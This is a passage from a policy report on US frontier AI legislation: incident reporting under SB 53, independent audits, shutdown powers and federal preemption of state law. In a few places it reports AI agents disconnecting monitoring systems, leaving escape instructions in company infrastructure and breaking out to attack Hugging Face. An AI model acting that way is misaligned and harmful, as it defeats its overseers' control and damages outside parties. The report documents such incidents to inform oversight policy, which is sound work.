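No official figures yet show how many incidents developers have reported to California. The Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature its first summary on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect. California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives that due date and shows no filing. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

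Outsiders cannot get the individual reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The yearly summary will combine the incidents and remove the names. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may also have to leave out many details to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

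The January count could be low even if much had gone wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, may be missing from it. The office must accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion, but the office has to review only the reports that developers submit.

New York and California also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if their agencies approve one. New York would still get copies of the federal reports, but California's statute doesn't require copies, so a future federal rule could leave California with less information than it receives now.

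### Why companies disclosed incidents anyway

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to identify itself as the source of the attack, but the company was under pressure when it did so. Hugging Face had already published its own account, and the FBI knew about the intrusion. Investigators might have traced the agent to OpenAI, and the company would have looked much worse if it had stayed silent.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. They may have searched their own records after reading about OpenAI's case, or they may have already known and decided it was now safer to speak. Either way, OpenAI's example seems to have mattered more than California's reporting law, which had been in force for seven months.

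Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. This motive may explain part of how OpenAI talked about the incident afterwards, but it doesn't explain the disclosure itself well, since the disclosure drew demands from 15 attorneys general within two weeks and was followed by a lawsuit from California.

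Voluntary disclosure also left out the earlier warnings. The attorneys general learned from news reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in previous tests and that an agent had left escape instructions in OpenAI's infrastructure. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before they attacked Hugging Face. On the day the attorneys general sent their letter, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

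## Independent audits and shutdown powers, dropped and later revived

SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to switch a model off, but California left both out of SB 53. By July 2026, Illinois had made audits compulsory, and Congress had a bill that would let the government order a company to stop using a model. The audit rule fairly clearly comes from the earlier state bills, but the federal shutdown power probably does not, and it works differently from the provision California dropped.

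### Audits that kept getting cut

The audit duty was a fairly late addition to SB 1047. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits from 2028, and lawmakers later moved the start to January 2026. After the veto, legislators in at least four states tried again:

- In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) less than five months after the veto. It called for an audit at least once every calendar year. A later Didech bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits with child-safety rules for chatbots.
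- In New York and California, the RAISE Act and SB 53 each included audits for a time in 2025, until lawmakers removed them.
- Michigan's HB 4668 includes compulsory audits but was still pending in June 2026.

CSIS blamed industry opposition for the cuts in New York and California, and warned that Michigan's provision might go the same way.

### How an Illinois audit will work

Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to start.

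The company chooses its own auditor and doesn't need state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience hiring people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI safety has none as settled, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

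Auditors will check whether the company publishes and follows its safety framework, issues the required reports about new models and internal use, and avoids misleading statements. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a different section of the act. Auditors must say whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

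Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, promises in its framework to spend two weeks testing each new model for help with biological weapons. If it spends three days, the auditor should report the difference. If the framework promises only three days and Alder keeps that promise, the auditor can report full compliance, even if three days is far too short. A company could therefore pass an Illinois audit with a dangerous model. An evaluation is different because outsiders test the model itself, though CSIS discusses both as "third-party evaluations".

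Alder must show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

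If those officials ask for more, the act entitles them only to a redacted report. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full version on request, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. But the Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some anyway.

The public may have to wait for the first audit results, because Illinois companies do not need a framework under the act until the day the audit duty begins, and the act sets no deadline for an auditor to finish.

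### Why audits survived in Illinois

On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that replaced the entire text of SB 315. The legislature passed the bill ten days later. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology, reported votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

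*Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" and that the bill set "a new standard" for state and federal lawmakers to consider.

This was a considerable change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic worried that audits could become another way to penalize companies before any harm occurred. The Illinois audit's narrower scope probably explains part of the change. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with safety duties that included reasonable care, so they could have faulted a company for poor judgment. Illinois auditors mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do. The companies may also have wanted a moderate model for federal law,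 which would explain why Fernandez mentioned federal lawmakers.

The wording of the Illinois act's audit clause shows that it originated in SB 1047. That bill would have made developers "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance", in LegiPlex's summary. The Illinois act has nearly the same phrase, and both texts require the company to keep the full report for as long as the model is available, plus five years. Illinois drafters may have copied the clause from one of the bills that came in between. Didech's 2025 bill, for example, had already used SB 1047's term for a safety framework, "safety and security protocol".

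### From auditors to licensed verifiers

On 15 May 2026, two weeks before the Illinois bill passed, New York Senator Gounardes introduced S10373, a bill to bring back audits in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). The Assembly received a matching bill on 29 July (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The bill text in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a page from a site that tracks New York bills, would also require the auditor to report where a company's framework was too vague to check. The auditor would examine whether the company had redacted too much and whether its public statements matched the findings. From 2029, companies could use only auditors accredited by the state's new AI office, which could also bar auditors' employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time afterwards.

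The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require two kinds of outside checks. The first is a yearly compliance audit for large developers. Much of its wording, including the test of auditors' competence, is identical to the Illinois clause. The second would require only the very largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether their precautions were good enough and report at least every six months.

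The verifier would decide whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law in force assigns that judgment to outsiders. Weighing the benefits against the risk would be very hard. If Alder expected its model to produce $50 billion in benefits and to carry a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, the verifier would have to compare the two with no agreed method.

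The consequences of a bad assessment are also limited. The company would have to say within 14 days what it had done or planned to do in response, and publish a redacted version of the assessment within 30 days. It could face penalties for failures such as refusing access or not responding, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice.

| Text | What the outsider judges | Who qualifies | What officials could see |
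|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | Auditors who follow state rules | Full report on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with framework, publication and honesty rules | Competent outsiders without financial ties | Redacted report |
| New York S10373 | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, and the accuracy of public statements | State-accredited auditors, from 2029 | Full report on request |
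| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compliance with the framework | Same test as Illinois | Full copy for the Department of Commerce; redacted for others |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Whether precautions are adequate | Federally licensed bodies | Full report |

### Did SB 813 supply the idea?

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers have more in common with another California bill, SB 813, than with SB 1047. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 of 2025, which did not become law, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Applicants would have needed independence from the AI industry and a plan for judging risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the same of its verifiers.

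The idea could plausibly have passed from SB 813 to the FRONTIER Act through Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted SB 813 and has campaigned for "independent verification organizations", the term the FRONTIER Act uses. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already included licensed verifiers in their early June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

SB 813 made certification voluntary and, as first written, offered certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and protects the verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct led to death or serious injury.

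The sponsors' explanation of the bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), doesn't mention SB 813. SB 813 probably influenced the bill, but this is unproven. Fathom could have taken the same idea to Congress even if California had never considered it, so this example fits the explanation that the same people shaped many of the texts at least as well as the explanation that failed bills shaped later ones.

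### The dispute over audits

Gounardes argues in his memo for the New York bill that without audits, disputes about compliance "play out in the press", and the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company. The dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex fits that description. He also argues that companies cut corners when they think their rivals are doing so, and compares the proposal to the financial audits that large companies already undergo. Yoshua Bengio argued during the debate over Europe's code that companies should not "grade their own homework".

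Critics can reply that AI auditors lack the established rules and large profession that financial auditors have. Europe's code lets a company go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. Illinois has no such exception, although companies there have until 2028 to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

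Independence is a harder problem, because a company will choose and pay the people who check it. Banning payment by results does not stop an auditor from wanting to be hired again. New York's accreditation rules would help, as would the FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers send their assessments to the government and the company at the same time. Protecting verifiers from most lawsuits removes one reason for them to be careful, but without that protection few firms might take the work, because one mistake could make them liable for a catastrophe.

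Compliance audits also give companies a reason to promise less, because a short, modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. Alder could improve its audit results by deleting its most demanding commitments. The proposed New York audit would expose vague promises but not weak ones. Only the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would address both, which is a good argument for them even though their standard is difficult.

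### From a shutdown duty to a shutdown power

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. The June 2024 version also required operators of computing clusters to be able to cut off resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. But no official could have ordered a shutdown directly, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court to do so.

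CSIS blurs this difference when it writes that even the strictest European legislators never considered "mandatory shutdown authority". But CSIS is right that the provision went further than anything in the EU's AI Act and had little support afterwards. None of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it.

Opponents worried most about open models, which anyone can download. A developer can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, so a strict duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on releasing such models. SB 1047's final text therefore limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which made it workable but left out the copies that would be hardest to recall. A sudden shutdown could also harm customers who depended on the model, and the bill required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

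Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users or uses. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

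Suppose the Secretary serves Alder with a provisional order on 1 March:

1. Alder must comply on the order's terms as soon as it receives it. The Secretary would normally have given it notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. Alder has until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary then has up to 30 days to hold one and decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
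3. The provisional order expires by 15 April. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

Alder could challenge the provisional order in court only after the Secretary had issued a final one, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could lose the use of its most valuable product for six weeks on the decision of one political appointee. The bill's safeguards are the hearing, the short time limits and a duty to notify Congress within three days. The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed.

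Another weakness is that the Secretary might not use the power. Licensed verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would have verifiers. For other developers, the Secretary would depend mostly on incident reports. Even after a referral, the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" act.

The FRONTIER Act also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers build the ability to shut a model down, so the government could order a shutdown that the company was not prepared to carry out. An order also would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the model. A complete law would probably need both SB 1047's requirement and the power to order a shutdown.

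### A power that also limits the government

Section 8 would restrict the government as well as companies. Federal officials, including the president, could not use any other law to stop or limit a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If they tried, the company could sue.

Earlier actions by the executive branch help explain that clause. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in April 2026, officials considered requiring companies to prove their models safe before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The sponsors may have wanted to replace improvised measures like this with a single procedure. But Section 8 might not have prevented the June order, since officials could still restrict a model for other reasons.

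LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the House bill's introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July, and no action since.

Senate negotiators were working on a different version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This is close to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which no state has enacted. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

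Anthropic's proposal was narrower. The Next Web reported in October that the company had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would better protect companies from mistaken or political orders, but it could delay a block by days when a model was already causing harm. The bill also would not have required outside evaluators to be licensed.

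| Text | Kind of provision | Who decides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Duty to be able to shut down | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Before training begins |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Court order against a release | A court | Unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Government order | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Imminent catastrophic risk |
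| Senate draft | Government power to block a release | Government, subject to challenge in court | Models it judges unsafe |
| Anthropic's bill | Court order | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

### Memory or alarm?

Lawmakers may have revived these ideas because they remembered the earlier bills, or because events in 2026 made the ideas look necessary. The earlier bills explain the text of the audit clause. Didech was proposing audits in February 2025, long before Mythos, and the Illinois clause still has SB 1047's wording. Events in 2026 may help explain why the clause passed, since similar ones failed in New York and California in 2025, and Illinois passed its version a few weeks after Mythos had changed the debate in Washington. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the Illinois law, because the governor signed it before the public knew of the attack.

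The people who wrote these bills mostly justified them by citing advances in AI. Didech said AI was developing so fast that states "have had no choice but to step in", Duball and White reported. Gounardes's memo says that once companies have disclosed that their systems can find major security flaws on their own, the case for independent verification "makes itself". The memo lists "None" under "prior legislative history", although his first draft of the RAISE Act had included an audit. The omission means little, because that heading usually refers to earlier versions of the same bill.

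Legislators also had a reason to talk about new dangers instead of old bills, since few would want to remind colleagues that a governor had vetoed the idea. In *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, Illinois House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch said the safeguards would keep the state from becoming "a 21st century Wild West". News reports were more direct about the Illinois law's origins. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described it as modeled on similar bills in California and New York.

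There is much less evidence that the sponsors drew on SB 1047 for the shutdown power. Section 8 shares no distinctive wording with that bill and gives the shutdown decision to a different party. The sponsors appear to have added it between early June and 21 July, the file date of their summary, which describes it. During that time, the government restricted Anthropic's models and news of the Hugging Face attack began to come out. Section 8 contains seventeen pages of detailed procedure, so the sponsors had probably started on it before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The export controls on Anthropic's models are a likelier prompt, though the summary doesn't mention them. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but only as state laws the federal bill is meant to override.

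## What happened after failed bills in other states

California passed a narrower law a year after its veto, but few other states have done the same. Connecticut and Virginia each passed a narrower AI law in 2026 after earlier bills had failed, but those earlier bills dealt mainly with discrimination in automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, and not with catastrophic risk. They are evidence of whether lawmakers try again after a defeat, but not of how SB 1047 affected frontier policy. Better evidence of SB 1047's effect comes from the frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, which died in spring 2026 after the White House intervened against them.

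### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut lawmakers failed twice to pass a broad law covering the companies that build AI systems and the businesses that use them, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview from Engine, a startup lobby group. The 2025 bill, SB 2, passed the Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Lamont worried that the bill could hamper innovation. He signed a narrower successor, SB 5, on 27 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

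SB 5 has separate rules for chatbots, social media, hiring software, AI-generated content and frontier developers. Under the hiring rules, which are closest to the subject of the failed bills, employers must tell applicants when they use such software, but the law doesn't require bias audits or risk assessments. Colorado similarly replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI with notice and disclosure rules that month, before the old law had taken effect. California's frontier AI legislation had also moved from duties of care to disclosure between SB 1047 and SB 53. Since the same change happened outside frontier AI, the veto of SB 1047 is probably not the main reason that AI bills end up requiring less.

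The frontier part of SB 5 draws more on California's law than on Connecticut's failed bills. It defines terms such as "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk", as the California and New York laws do, but it only protects whistleblowers and doesn't require safety frameworks, reports on new models or incident reports. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, the same wording as in California's SB 53. By January 2027, large frontier developers must also let employees report such dangers anonymously within the company, and must pass the reports to directors every quarter.

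This protection is weaker without the rest of California's law. Under SB 53, a safety tester at Alder, the invented large developer, can report the company for ignoring its safety framework. Connecticut has no framework rule, so she would need reason to believe that the danger itself was specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. Holland & Knight (2026) also write that companies must investigate reports and "take immediate action to eliminate dangers". If that reading is right, Connecticut would place a significant duty on companies to fix dangers they find, though the Future of Privacy Forum's summary doesn't mention it.

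Connecticut probably took the idea of whistleblower protection from SB 53, the California law that had taken it from the vetoed SB 1047.

### Virginia's study

In March 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094, a high-risk AI bill modeled on Colorado's law, and the veto stood, according to the legal guide Ungovr. Engine describes HB 797, which became law in April 2026, as the state's second attempt, with "a different design".

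HB 797 is only loosely connected to HB 2094. As introduced, it would have had the state license private bodies to check AI systems against safety standards, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). That approach is much closer to California's SB 813, which also failed, than to HB 2094. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that had promoted SB 813, celebrated the Virginia law and reported that it had passed by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

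By then, lawmakers had reduced HB 797 to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a system of independent verifiers was feasible. The standards the commission had to consider concern "personal injury and property damage", not discrimination. A new governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed the bill, so its enactment is also poor evidence that lawmakers had found a way to satisfy Youngkin.

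### The White House and three frontier bills

Sponsors in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee combined California's approach to frontier models with rules to protect children from chatbots. This made political sense because President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Nebraska's sponsor, Senator Tanya Storer, pointed to that exception at a hearing on her bill, but it wasn't enough to protect any of the three bills.

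**Utah.** Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. On 12 February, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks without proposing any changes that would satisfy them. According to KUER (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

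FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside on 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore didn't cause this first setback, although Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says it came days before the House acted. White House pressure could still explain the delay, because officials may already have been talking to Fiefia by then. The memo may have kept the bill from being revived. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocacy group in Utah, said the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The bill died on 6 March. That week, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to the pressure on Utah and other states.

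**Nebraska.** Nobody testified against Storer's LB1083 at its hearing on 9 February, but Tech Nebraska, an industry association, objected online that the bill was "overly broad" and could conflict with federal efforts, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*. The committee then voted 7 to 0 to replace the whole text with a chatbot bill (Nebraska Legislature, *Committee Statement LB1083*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes, though they may not have asked for this one.

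The replacement covered fewer subjects but was stricter. Storer's version mostly required companies to disclose how they managed risks, while the new text would have kept minors away from chatbots with human-like features and let users sue. Neither version became law, because the legislature postponed LB1083 indefinitely on 17 April. Three days earlier, the governor had approved chatbot rules from another senator's bill, LB1185, which Google had supported at the same February hearing. Those rules aren't a successor to LB1083, since both bills were before the legislature at the same time.

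**Tennessee.** On 7 April, Senator Ken Yager told a committee that the White House had called that morning about his bill, SB 2171, and that he was deleting parts of it as a result. He said the amended bill would not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer, "only chatbots." MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* also reported that the amendment had removed the frontier rules. But StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described a bill that still covered large frontier developers, with narrower definitions. Yager's account is probably the better guide to the 7 April amendment, but senators filed more amendments the following week.

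The Tennessee Senate sent the bill back to committee on 15 April. The House passed its version 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The legislature adjourned on 23 April without a final Senate vote.

Besides the White House, the trade groups NetChoice and CCIA had also opposed the Tennessee bill. Opponents' stated reasons in these states concerned federal policy more than SB 1047. An exception was Sean Owings, a Nebraska state employee speaking for himself, who warned the committee against "cloning California's failed policies" and cited Newsom's veto. His testimony alone is weak evidence that the veto had turned other states against such bills.

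### What the bills copied from California and New York

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan compared several of these bills early in the year in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They found that Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduced California's text. Michigan's HB 4668, which also requires audits, was closer to the original RAISE Act, and therefore to SB 1047.

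Nebraska's bill borrowed from SB 53. Both define catastrophic risk with nearly the same list of crimes. California's list ends with "theft by false pretense", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) and Utah's bill have "theft by deception" in the same place. The drafters seem to have copied the sentence and changed one term.

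They also changed something more important, the definition of a critical safety incident:

| Event | California SB 53 | Nebraska LB1083 and Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals model weights | Reportable if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Always reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Also reportable if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

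Both bills would therefore have covered the near misses that California had mostly cut from SB 53. Either definition would probably have required OpenAI to report its agent's attack on Hugging Face. The bills also protected employees generally, so Alder's sales engineer would have qualified as a whistleblower. Nebraska's bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier developer, a power that California had also cut and that Tech Nebraska objected to.

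One advocacy group links at least two of the bills. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit, told the Nebraska Legislature (2026) that he had worked with the sponsors to develop LB1083. StateScoop reported that he also presented the Tennessee bill to a state advisory council. Tennessee's bill had the same title as one of Representative Didech's bills in Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. These connections fit the account that a small circle of people shaped many of the texts. Ideas California had rejected were back in other states' bills within months, although none of these versions passed.

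### How often a narrower successor passed

| Failed bill | Successor | What was lost | What was gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's two broad bills, the later one SB 2 (2025) | SB 5 (2026) | A single framework for high-risk AI | Rules on chatbots, notices about hiring software and protection for frontier whistleblowers |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | HB 797 (2026), loosely | Binding rules for high-risk AI | A study of independent verification |
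| Utah HB 286 (2026) | None that session | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | The House speaker's promise of further study |
| Nebraska LB1083 (2026) | None that session | Much the same as in Utah | A proposal for a formal study |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 (2026) | None that session | Child-safety plans and any frontier duties left after the amendments | Nothing visible |

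Two of these five states passed a narrower successor, or only one did if HB 797 is too different from HB 2094 to count. None of the three frontier bills had an enacted successor by the end of its session. If SB 1047 is included, one of four frontier bills had an enacted successor.

These numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate. Connecticut and Virginia are also well known partly because something followed their failures, which makes success look more common than it is. It is too early to judge the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, which died only in March and April 2026. SB 53 took a year, and these bills' sponsors won't have a real chance to try again until the regular sessions of 2027.

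The count excludes Michigan and Massachusetts, whose bills were still pending in June. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed no Massachusetts law as enacted by 3 August. The five states named in MultiState's summary of White House pressure don't include Michigan or Massachusetts, so federal opposition probably isn't the only reason frontier bills stall.

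Nebraska's LB1083 had the clearest follow-up after it failed. Storer proposed a study of AI legislation to help lawmakers write future bills, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026) describes LB1083 at length. In Tennessee, the House passed HB 1898 unanimously, but the vote led to neither a frontier AI law nor a plan to study one. The state did pass a separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, though Engine says the final version only orders a study of chatbot regulation.

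Some bills fail even after a governor signs them. In 2025, Virginia enacted HB 2124, a bill on synthetic digital content, on the condition that the legislature approve it again the next year. Ungovr reports that the legislature never did, so the main provisions had no effect. Failures like this attract little attention, so a count based on well-known bills probably overstates how often defeated proposals return.

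## Whether the bills provoked the campaign to override state law

Frontier bills probably did not start the campaign for preemption (federal law overriding state law), though they became some of its targets. Congress debated a ban on state AI laws in mid-2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law, and federal officials have since complained most often about Colorado's law on automated decisions. When the White House drafted an attack on a frontier law, it chose California's SB 53, which had passed, rather than the failed SB 1047.

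### The moratorium

In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium could have overridden state law directly, because a valid act of Congress takes priority over state law. Its supporters used federal broadband money as an incentive and added an exception for children's online safety (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*), but the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer 2025, *The State of State AI Law*).

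When the moratorium debate began, SB 1047 had been vetoed and SB 53 covered little besides whistleblowers and CalCompute. New York's legislature did not pass the RAISE Act until the debate was under way. Colorado already had its 2024 AI law, and legislators across the country had introduced hundreds of other AI bills. The moratorium would have frozen many state laws, but none of them regulated frontier AI.

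SB 1047 could still have mattered as a warning. After the veto, the newsletter From the New World announced a draft federal bill to preempt state law. This directly links SB 1047 to one preemption proposal, but it does not show that Congress got the idea from that draft.

The White House had also committed to preemption before Newsom signed SB 53. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, CSIS notes. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

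### The December 2025 order

*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported in November that Republicans in Congress had next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, despite objections from Republican governors. That attempt failed too. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) says a draft executive order leaked on 20 November and was then apparently paused. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December.

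A president generally cannot cancel a state law, and Bullock points out that Trump's order did not claim to. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump instead gave federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only responsibility would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
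- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states on it ineligible for some broadband money. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
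- White House advisers had to draft a preemption proposal for Congress.

If the Commerce Department listed the RAISE Act as onerous, Alder, the invented large developer, would still have to register with New York's AI office and report incidents there. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) that companies should keep complying with a state law until a court blocks it.

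### Which laws officials named

The leaked draft is the best evidence that a frontier law helped provoke the order. In the copy reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, the White House called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and the suspicion behind it "purely speculative". It blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning the use of public fear to obtain rules that suit particular interests. But in the same paragraph the White House also attacked Colorado's law and complained of more than 1,000 state AI bills, so the passage doesn't show which of the three grievances mattered most.

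The signed order names only Colorado's law. Bullock thought the deletion made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that officials would target SB 53. The order still required the Commerce Department to list any law that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That could describe SB 53, but Colorado's law also had disclosure requirements.

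Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to list both Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act. According to S&P, they argued that New York was becoming a "de facto national regulator".

| Date | Text | State bills or laws it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Leaked draft order | California's SB 53, Colorado's law |
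| December 2025 | Signed order | Colorado's law |
| February 2026 | White House memo to Utah's Senate majority leader | Utah's HB 286 |
| February 2026 | Letter from Evans and Langworthy | Colorado's law, New York's RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | None |
| April 2026 | Justice Department court filing | Colorado's law |
| July 2026 | FTC's proposed policy statement | Colorado's law |

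Five of these seven texts mention Colorado's law and three mention a frontier AI bill or law, but none mentions SB 1047. This weakens the claim that SB 1047's failure provoked the campaign, as does the leaked draft's attack on a milder law that had been enacted.

The March recommendations don't name any law, but some of them fit frontier bills closely. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Bills that require developers to test a model before release, or that hold them liable when someone misuses it, would be obvious targets. Another recommendation, that states should not burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI, fits Colorado's law better than it fits the frontier bills.

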